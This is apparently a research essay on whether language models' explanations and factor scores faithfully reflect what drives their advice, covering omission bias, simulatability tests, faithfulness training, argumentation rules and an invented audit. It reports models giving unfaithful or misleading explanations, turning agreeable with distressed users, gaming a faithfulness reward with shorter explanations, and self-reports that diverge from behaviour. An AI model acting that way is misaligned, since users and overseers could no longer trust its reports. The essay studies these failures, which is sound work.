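Part of the rise may be kindness. Four of the eight rated items were encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone, and a decent adviser would be gentler with someone who is burnt out without thinking any better of their plan. The other four, which covered warnings and calls for caution, are more relevant to the advice, but Shin and colleagues report only the total. Burnout is also a real reason to leave a job, so the two users' situations were not quite the same.

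The study didn't ask for factor scores or check whether the models gave the user's distress as a reason. A list containing only risk, long-term benefit, regret and ease would leave out a model's reason whether it was legitimate (the model took burnout into account) or bad (it simply became more agreeable). A factor for the user's wellbeing could help a reader tell the two apart, but only if its score reflected how much wellbeing actually influenced the advice.

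### A preference for doing nothing

Models may also favour the option that requires no action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models with 285 people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models favoured inaction more than people did and, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. The researchers found both biases in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot but not in the same model before that training, so the training may have caused them.

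Inaction may well be the better choice, so recommending it often isn't a bias. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, therefore asked about each dilemma twice, reversing the outcome of doing nothing. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects.

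| Should the driver ask the friend to do it? | Should the driver stop the friend? | What the answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer is left alive |
| No | No | The driver does nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The driver intervenes |

Only the first two pairs of answers are consistent about whether the deer should live. A model that answers "no" twice gives advice that would let the deer live in one version and die in the other, and Lee and colleagues count this as *omission bias*.

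Across 218 dilemmas, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias in 22.7 per cent of dilemmas, so its low rate doesn't mean it was consistent. Some newer models fell in between, including Grok 4.3 (11.9 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.9 per cent). These rates are higher than for typical dilemmas, because the researchers kept only cases on which schools of moral philosophy disagreed. In a random sample that also included easier dilemmas, the average for the main eight models fell from about 30 to 17 per cent.

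Doing nothing always corresponds to "no" in this test, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no". Either one would distort advice, but they need different remedies. Rephrasing the question so that inaction is the "yes" answer would distinguish them.

Average omission bias rose from 30.0 to 40.4 per cent when models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it before deciding. It fell to 14.0 per cent when they reasoned step by step before answering, although the opposite bias rose from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early may then rationalise it.

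In the job example, a user could ask whether to leave for the startup or, having already accepted the offer, whether to withdraw and stay. A model with omission bias would answer "no" both times, so it would advise staying in the first case and joining the startup in the second. Ease of implementation is the only listed factor that could account for this, because not acting is usually easier. If the ease ratings of 9 for staying and 5 for the startup swap once the user has accepted, and ease has a weight of 0.1, the startup still scores higher both times, by 6.9 to 5.2 and then by 7.3 to 4.8. The scores therefore don't fit the advice to stay in the first case. To fit both answers, ease would need a weight of more than about 0.37, with the other weights shrinking in proportion. Reporting such a weight would at least show that the model gave great importance to not having to act.

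## Do stated reasons help predict what the model will advise next?

Most of the tests so far check explanations for flaws, such as an influence left out. A more favourable test measures how much an explanation tells the reader. If a model's stated reasons carry information about what determines its advice, someone who has read them should predict its answers to related cases better than someone who hasn't. For example, if a model's main stated reason for recommending the startup is its long-term benefit, a reader would expect different advice if the startup's prospects were much worse.

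### The normalised gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on seven kinds of question with two possible answers. Six asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. The seventh asked which of two fatal crashes a self-driving car should choose. Each model gave an answer and an explanation.

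For each case, the researchers found others in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. A second language model, the predictor, saw a pair of these cases and the first model's answer to one of them, then predicted the first model's answer to the other. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs and averaged the results of five predictors.

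The researchers generated the crash dilemmas and took the other cases from existing datasets. Five of these datasets contain real records, which keeps the related cases plausible, while the one on employees is synthetic. When they tried editing one concept at a time instead, they got unrealistic cases, such as an executive on a very low salary and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

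The measure is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the room for improvement. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

Suppose a predictor guesses a model's advice in 200 job cases. It gets 140 right (70 per cent) without explanations and 158 right (79 per cent) with them. Accuracy rises by 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent.

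A normalised gain of 30 per cent doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the explanations were faithful. The explanations could have corrected 30 predictions and made 12 correct ones wrong, which would also leave 18 more correct overall. If the predictor had started at 90 per cent accuracy, the same normalised gain would have raised it only to 93 per cent.

### What the explanations added

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Normalised gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows ten of the models.

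| Model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
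| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

Size made a clear difference only among small models. The gain rose with model size throughout the Qwen family, but the best Gemma model had 4 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet did better than the larger Opus. More reasoning helped Claude Sonnet slightly but did not help GPT-5.2.

The gains stayed positive when Mayne and colleagues changed the set of predictors, reworded the prompts, or hid the model's first answer from the predictor. They were smaller but still positive when the predictor read the chain of thought instead of the explanation. The gains shrank as the related cases became less similar.

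The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the crash dilemmas, which are the closest to advice because they are the only task that asks what someone should do. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models made the predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

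In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That description may be too strong, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

### Another model's explanation works almost as well

An explanation could also help by showing the predictor how models in general assess heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was still 28.0 to 33.2 per cent, depending on the family, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 per cent for the models' own explanations. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain therefore didn't depend on models explaining their own answers.

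A high gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's own decision, though the explanation may still be faithful, since two models may decide on the same grounds. The small advantage of the models' own explanations, 1.7 to 4.3 points, is better evidence. It appeared in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues attribute it to self-knowledge.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it after training on the same data.

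Some of the gain comes from fewer false predictions of change. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictors wrongly expected a different answer 17 to 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with it. Assuming that the model would repeat its answer would have avoided these mistakes without any explanation. Almost any confident argument for the first answer might also reduce them, which could be partly why another model's explanation works so well.

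Better predictors also gained less from the explanations, which raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had less room to improve, but its gain was also smaller as a share of the possible improvement, at 23 per cent compared with 34 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

### Human readers and surprising behaviour

Stated reasons seem to help people very little in predicting a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent when they saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

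The participants always saw the explanation on their second look at a question, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice. Even so, an explanation can make people much surer that they understand a model without making them much better at predicting it, and a table of factor scores may do the same. In the same role, weak language models gained about 30 points and stronger ones about 15, so they are a poor substitute for human readers here.

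Explanations may also fail when a model does something odd. Karvonen and colleagues searched user conversations, most of them real, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short program would do in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. The predictor had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

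The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour. On this task, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by confidently describing effects that often didn't occur. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped even the strongest predictor. The results may differ because explanations mostly give the ordinary reasons for an ordinary answer. Someone who gets strange advice needs an explanation more, but may get a less informative one.

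### Do scores predict better than prose?

None of these studies gave factor scores to the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest, comparing importance scores with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to 1,204 follow-up questions about the same passages.

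A separate program, not the models, calculated the importance scores by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changed. Hong and Roth then put the result into words, as in "The model mainly relies on the sentence…", without the numbers. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the percentage of exactly correct predictions, with the range across the three models.

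| What the predictor read | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The highest-scoring sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most important word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A short explanation requested along with the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent paraphrase of the highest-scoring evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

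Step-by-step prose did best, but a quoted sentence did better than a short justification. For one model, the highest-scoring sentence added 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one added only 4.5, so the scores did help identify useful evidence.

However, the prompts that Hong and Roth print include the questions but not the passage. A quoted sentence may therefore have helped the predictor by supplying facts needed for the follow-up question, regardless of what it revealed about the model. This would also explain why paraphrasing the evidence removed most of the benefit. In one example, the quoted sentence says that an engineer invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805, but the paraphrase mentions only the patent.

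Question answering of this kind is also quite unlike advice. The passage usually determines the answer, and the follow-up asks for a different fact, so the predictor never has to work out how the model weighs one consideration against another. The questions in the study by Mayne and colleagues are closer to advice, because the question stays the same while the facts of the case change.

Scores could in principle allow more exact predictions of advice than prose. In the job example, the startup's total is 2.9 plus half its rating for long-term benefit, and the total for staying is 5.2. A reader can calculate that the advice should switch to staying if the startup's long-term rating falls below 4.6, which they couldn't do from an explanation that only praises the startup's prospects.

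The ratings alone don't give one either. With the other weights considered earlier (0.6 for regret and 0.2 for long-term benefit), the advice would switch only below 2.5. If the model reports the wrong weights, the reader will make a precise but wrong prediction.

### Is prediction enough?

An explanation can help readers predict a model's advice even if it doesn't describe what produced that advice. The model described earlier, for example, responds to the user's excitement but cites the startup's good prospects. Excited users usually describe good prospects, so a reader who believes the explanation will predict most of the advice correctly. The prediction fails when an excited user's startup is about to go bankrupt, and a test will reveal this only if it includes such cases.

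Mayne and colleagues wrote their cases from templates and varied only the facts, so their test couldn't reveal whether influences such as the user's tone or the order of the options affected the advice. A wrong explanation can also predict well because facts in real records are correlated, and changing one or two features breaks only some of those correlations.

A faithful explanation may not improve predictions, for instance if the reader had already guessed the reason. Karvonen and colleagues also gave their predictors three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none of them helped. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the first caused the second. Information about a model's internal workings therefore does not necessarily help predict what it will do.

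The usual reply to the objection is that people want explanations so they can predict what a model will do. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses the normalised gain to measure faithfulness, argues that people usually read explanations to learn which features a model relies on. Karvonen and colleagues go further and define an explanation as an experimentally testable claim about the model's behaviour, not an account of its internal computation.

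This reply is convincing for a company that has to know how a model will treat its next thousand customers. It also applies to individual users more than it first appears to. Someone who wonders whether the model would still recommend the startup if they had children, or if they had sounded less keen, wants a prediction about a related case. But an accurate prediction doesn't show whether the advice is any good, and even if explanations improve predictions a lot on average, the one this user received may be uninformative.

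### Should explanations be judged by what people can do with them?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. They give three reasons:

- *Outputs vary between runs.* The same model can give a different answer and a different explanation to an identical prompt, so a single run proves little.
- *Small changes in wording matter.* Removing a comma can change an answer, which makes it hard to say which inputs count as similar.
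- *Altered inputs can mislead.* A model may fall back on its general knowledge when part of the input is missing, or respond to something artificial in the edited text.

The first objection is a good one against careless tests, but researchers can repeat each prompt and measure the variation. Mayne and colleagues did this for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. A predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8 per cent for Qwen and 91.0 per cent for Gemma. The actual gains were about 35 per cent, so random variation accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100 per cent and a seventh of Gemma's.

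Tests need a control for sensitivity to wording, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning the same. But this sensitivity does little to defend the explanations. If a comma changes the advice from "stay" to "join", an explanation that mentions only the startup's prospects omits something that affected the advice.

The third objection applies to some tests more than others, and using real records avoids much of the problem with artificial text. The tests are also partly meant to detect when a model falls back on general knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. They say little about prediction tests, which they set aside as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

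They propose judging explanations by *actionability* as well as faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without explanations, but they report none.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that a test of this kind can find failures that checking the reasons would miss. It studies explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, such as those for public housing in the United States. In one case, a family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The model's explanation, that the assets are too high, is true. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be disqualified because it owns the home.

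Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven such systems of rules. When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether an explanation cited a correct one was no better than a coin toss for predicting whether acting on the explanation could reverse the decision. When three small models said exactly what the person should change, following their instructions worked in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

A user could have the same problem with advice. If a model says that the startup is too risky, the user might negotiate a severance package and ask again, and the model might then say that the move would be too difficult. The first reason may have been true, but it wasn't the model's only reason for advising against the startup. To be actionable here, an explanation has to include more information about how the model decides, so it still has to be faithful.

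Arunkumar could check every case by running the rules again with the changed facts. Repeating the question to a model shows whether its advice changes, but not whether the new advice is better. To judge that, researchers would need to know how people's decisions turned out, but someone who joins the startup never finds out how staying would have gone.

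## How can the scores be made more faithful, and how can this be checked?

Developers can train a model to report its reasons more accurately, or they can calculate the advice from the scores instead of asking the model for it. Both approaches have been tried, and both still need an audit.

### Rewarding a model for citing what influenced it

Plunkett and colleagues improved models' reported weights by training them on the correct ones, but for most advice nobody knows the correct weights. Cheah and colleagues get around this by taking the reward from the model's own behaviour. They run a counterfactual test by inserting a word or phrase into a question, then reward the explanation if it matches the result:

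r = 1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true; otherwise r = 0

In the example about Jordan, the explanation should mention the secrecy only if the word "secretly" changed the answer. Training then makes the rewarded explanations more likely.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on examples with random adverbs inserted and, separately, on examples with hints inserted, such as a teacher's opinion. The insertion had changed the answer in half the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would average only 0.5.

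The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between influence and mention. For random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If both kinds of error were equally common, 0.54 would mean the model was right to mention or omit the word 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. For hints, the paper gives 0.664 and 0.607, but it prints the same two figures for a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying error.

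In that other experiment, the models became fairly good at answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but their explanations still tended to leave out its influence. A model may therefore be able to identify that a factor mattered when asked about it directly, and still give it a low score in a list.

The training carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints after training on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model improved on random words after training on hints. Training on planted influences is therefore unlikely to make a model disclose influences that nobody planted, such as the user's excitement about a startup.

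A model can also learn to satisfy the reward without explaining itself better. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a wrong mention, but they give the reader less information. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models were copying out the question to make sure they included the right word. But their software looks only for forms of the inserted word, so it would apparently count "the word *secretly* made no difference" as a mention. They also recorded before training which insertions were influential and did not update the record, although training may have changed the models' answers.

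### Training on one-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built explanations for a model to imitate. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell:

influence of word w = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without w)

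When a model classifies the sentiment of "I hate waking up early", blanking out "hate" might lower the probability of "negative" more than blanking out any other word, so "hate" becomes the target explanation for training. Researchers trained two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the models kept their other skills. An explanation counted as faithful if blanking out the word it named changed the model's answer.

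| Task | Tulu-2 7B, before and after | Tulu-2 13B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Is this post positive or negative? | 12.0% → 30.0% | 14.0% → 25.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 19.9% → 45.7% | 17.7% → 29.9% |
| What is this headline about? | 24.8% → 19.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |

The rates look low partly because removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer. On a sample of the posts, removing even the most influential word changed the answer only 34 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. Both models ended up close to these limits on that task.

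The improvement partly generalised. When the models could list any number of words, faithfulness on the posts still roughly doubled, to 45 per cent for the smaller model and 44 per cent for the larger. The larger model, trained only on posts, gained 7 points on the sentence task and 4 on headlines. Training it to name the important word also made it better at rewriting a text so that its own answer would change, a task that wasn't in its training.

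Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned a trick that suits the test. They found that the larger model named words like "hate" for posts and "Iraq" or "Google" for headlines, and took this variety as a sign of a more general ability. But a model could produce the same lists without any information about its own processing, by naming whichever word most obviously signals the answer. Swapping in another model's explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did, would help to show whether the model is doing this.

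The same method could work for factor scores. Developers could equalise each factor in turn, see which change lowers the probability of the recommendation most, and train the model to give that factor the highest score. They would then need to judge the result using a different test that includes at least one kind of influence that never appeared in training.

### Letting the scores decide

The alternative is to collect the scores first and have a program turn them into advice using a published rule. In the job example, the model would supply the eight ratings, the user would supply the weights, and the program would recommend the job with the higher total. Nothing else would affect the result, as in Bina and colleagues' ranking of climate policies.

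Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, apply this idea to yes-or-no questions. A model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, then rates from 0 to 100 per cent how compelling each one is. A fixed formula combines the ratings:

V = v0 + (1 − v0) × (s − a) if the support s is stronger

V = v0 − v0 × (a − s) if the attack a is stronger

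Here v0 is the claim's starting score and V is its final score. The system accepts the claim if V is above 0.5. Supporting arguments with strengths s1, s2, … have a joint strength of 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)…, and attacking arguments combine the same way. Each argument can also have arguments for and against it, which raise or lower its strength just as they would a claim's score.

Suppose the claim is that the user should join the startup, and v0 is a neutral 0.5. The model scores the argument from better prospects at 0.8 and the argument from risk at 0.6. V is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the advice is to join. If the user knows the firm is short of money and raises the risk argument's score to 0.9, V falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the advice changes.

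Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of a supporting argument never lowers V, and that raising the score of an attacking argument never increases it. A user who objects to ordinary chatbot advice has no such guarantee. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents an interactive version in which users can change the arguments and see the verdict update.

### When the rule gives worse answers

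A rule can be completely transparent but less accurate than the model. Freedman and colleagues compared the two on sets of 500 true or false claims. The table shows accuracy with one argument on each side.

| Model and claims | Asked directly | Arguments alone | Arguments plus the model's confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 62% | 71% |
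| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |

In the last column, v0 is the model's own confidence that the claim is true, instead of 0.5. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it also brings back a verdict that the explanation doesn't account for. If v0 is 0.9, the support 0.5 and the attack 0.8, then V = 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.63. The system accepts the claim because v0 is high, even though the attack is stronger than the support.

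Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, found the same pattern with a newer model. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar discussions. It was right 74.4 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 65.7 per cent with Freedman and colleagues' method and a neutral starting score. Han and colleagues reached 78.4 per cent by drawing the arguments from the speakers themselves and taking the starting score from a second model. The second model alone scored 77.0 per cent, and their method with a neutral starting score reached 74.8 per cent. When the second model was at least 80 per cent confident, the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones, so they helped mainly when it was less confident.

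The rule may also give different advice from the model, although its advice is more repeatable. When Freedman and Toni added up the decisiveness scores for each option and chose the higher total, two versions or repeats of the same problem gave the same result 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for the model's direct choices. But the most common result matched the choice predicted from the model's revealed weights in only 73.8 per cent of problems, compared with 87.0 per cent for the most common direct choice.

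*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that writes and scores arguments before it is given any case. It uses clinical guidelines to build a set of arguments for and against each of nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has a condition for when it applies, such as one based on the patient's age. For a new patient, a model only extracts the facts. A program then keeps the arguments whose conditions are met and calculates a score for each treatment.

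Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, using labels based on an oncologist's rules. The model Qwen3-30B matched the labels 86 per cent of the time when it scored the treatments directly, and 63 to 88 per cent of the time with the eight versions of ArgEval. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 88 per cent directly and 44 to 85 per cent with ArgEval. An error in a shared argument affects every patient the argument applies to, which probably explains the wide range.

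Correcting one case can fix many others. Dejl and colleagues examined one patient who had received poor recommendations from a middling version. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about one radiotherapy regimen and clarified the definitions of two facts relevant to surgery. The match rate over all patients rose from 80 to 88 per cent. However, they already knew the right answer for this patient, whereas a user deciding about a job offer doesn't know the right answer.

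### Separating the estimate from the decision

Advice under risk needs an estimate of how likely each outcome is and a judgement of how much the outcomes matter. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether models combine the two sensibly. They gave six models multiple-choice questions with points for right and wrong answers and 0 for declining. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model that is right with probability p should answer only if

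p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−8) > 0

which means that p must be above 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

One method had the model answer the question, estimate its confidence and calculate the expected value in one reply. Another method used a separate request for each step. The table gives the average points per question.

| Method | Medical exams | General knowledge | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
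| Scoring explained | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one reply | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate requests | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
| Always declining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate requests helped a great deal, but on two of the three question sets the models would still have done better by declining every question. They could handle the arithmetic in isolation, since they declined 93 to 99 per cent of simple bets when an answer could only lose points. Under the same condition, they declined only 6 to 42 per cent of the science questions. Separate requests also helped two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, though current models may need less help.

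When a right answer gained 8 points and a wrong one lost only 1, separate requests made the results slightly worse, because the models still declined to answer some questions when even a blind guess would have gained points on average. A program could do the last step, deciding whether to answer, without such mistakes, but it couldn't correct a model that reports 95 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time.

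Wu and colleagues found that, on the general knowledge questions, models' confidence estimates were more accurate when the second request showed only the letter of their answer than when it also showed their reasoning. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's arguments for a choice can influence the scores that follow.

### What produced the scores?

Once a rule determines the advice from the scores, the doubts about the advice apply to the scores instead. The rule explains why a score of 0.8 for prospects led to "join", but not why the model gave that score. The user's excitement could have raised it, for example.

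A model that is shown the weights and rates both jobs in one reply could also pick ratings that produce the answer it was already likely to give. Requesting each rating separately, with the weights hidden, makes this harder. ArgEval goes further by scoring its arguments before it receives the patient's details. The test cases mention the patient's sex, which shouldn't affect the treatment. It could affect ArgEval's scores only if an argument's condition referred to it or if it influenced how the model extracted the other facts. However, a system that scores its arguments in advance can't respond to a relevant fact that they don't cover, such as a sick parent who lives near the user's current job.

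### An audit of 200 cases

The following audit is for a system that compares two job offers, gives a recommendation and scores its reasons. Its basic layout comes from Freedman and Toni, and all the results are invented.

Each of 200 cases describes both offers as low, medium or high on security, prospects, ease of starting and reversibility (how easily the person could return to their old job). Reversibility replaces regret, which auditors can't vary separately from the other factors. The auditors draw the levels independently and redraw any case in which one offer is at least as good as the other on all four factors. They also add an irrelevant factor, such as how late in the week the offer arrived.

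Each of the 200 cases appears in four orderings (two orders of the factors, each with either offer first), and the system answers each ordering three times, giving 2,400 recommendations. After each recommendation, the system gives every factor a decisiveness score from 0 to 1 and can name any other influence on a separate line.

| Part of the audit | What the system receives | Replies |
|---|---|---|
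| Main | Both offers, with a request for a recommendation and then scores | 2,400 |
| Fresh context | Both offers, with a request for scores only | 2,400 |
| Assigned choice | The same, after an inserted recommendation of one offer or the other | 4,800 |
| Equalised factor | The main request with one of the five factors set to medium for both offers, answered once per ordering | 4,000 |
| Unlisted cue | The main request plus a sentence of excitement about one offer, picked at random | 2,400 |

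The auditors estimate the revealed weights from 160 cases and use them to predict the recommendations in the other 40. They repeat this, holding out a different 40 each time, until they have predicted all 200. If the predictions are poor, there is no reliable driver to compare the scores with. Otherwise, they check whether the driver of each actual recommendation has the highest score among the factors that favour the recommended offer. The baseline is a random pick from those factors.

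| Result | Counts for faithfulness | Counts against | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score matches the driver | Much more often than a random pick | No more often | 74%, against 55% for a random pick |
| Top factor is the same in a fresh context | As often as between two main replies | Much less often | 70%, against 72% between main replies |
| Scores after an assigned choice | The same for either offer | Higher for factors that favour the assigned offer | Higher by 0.15 |
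| Advice changes when the top-scored factor is equalised | More often than for low-scored factors | No more often than when nothing changes | 46%, against 20% for the lowest-scored and 11% with no change |
| Irrelevant factor | Weight and score both near zero | One is clearly above zero and the other isn't | Both near zero |
| Unlisted cue | No effect, or the system names it | The advice shifts and the system doesn't name it | Favoured offer rises from 50% to 62%; 60 replies name the cue |

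In this invented case, the scores contain information about what drove the advice. The driver result is well above chance, even though the 2,400 replies provide less information than 2,400 independent observations would. For a rate of 74 per cent, the standard error would be 0.9 points if every reply were independent, but 3.1 points if all 12 replies to each case agreed. The auditors should calculate the standard error from the differences between cases.

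The assigned-choice result shows that the recommendation itself pulls the scores towards it. A shift of 0.15 could easily reorder two factors with similar scores. To avoid this, the company could collect its scores in a fresh context, where they pick out the same top factor about as reliably.

The clearest failure involves a cue that isn't among the listed reasons, the user's excitement about an offer. The system recommends an offer 12 percentage points more often when the user sounds excited about it, so the excitement changed at least 288 of the 2,400 recommendations. The system mentioned the excitement in only 60 replies, so it disclosed the influence in at most about a fifth of the replies that changed. The auditors should also check whether the scores moved to fit the new advice, which would hide the influence from readers.

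A system that calculates its advice from decisiveness scores would automatically do well on some of these tests, because equalising a high-scored factor changes the total. For such a system, the auditors should test whether the cue and the irrelevant factor change the scores, and whether the calculated advice is as good as the model's direct advice.

### Why a second model is not enough

Most of these results need only counting, but someone has to read the replies to decide whether they name the user's excitement as an influence. In many studies, another language model does this, which costs little. Model judges usually agree with each other, but that agreement can be misleading.

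In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models answer 300 questions about their typical behaviour, 30 times each. The questions covered chatbot habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. Three model judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

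The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, although people and model judges agreed fairly well (0.51). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

The result for responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request, is the most relevant to an audit. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with the human ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. An auditor who used only model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

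The evidence for this gap is modest. It comes from 25 models and one of five traits, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) without a correction for multiple tests. Contreras also studied general descriptions of behaviour, not reasons for particular decisions. But the risk applies to both, because models with similar training may share an idea of what a good answer looks like. Agreement among several judges can't reveal a bias they all have.

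Human readers aren't a fully reliable standard either, because individual raters in the study agreed only modestly and people can't see what caused a model's advice. But they can judge whether a reply names the user's excitement as a reason. In the job audit, two people could read a few hundred replies without knowing which part of the audit each came from, and the auditors could report how often the model judge disagreed with these readers. The auditors could check whether the excitement changed the advice by counting recommendations, which doesn't require a judge.
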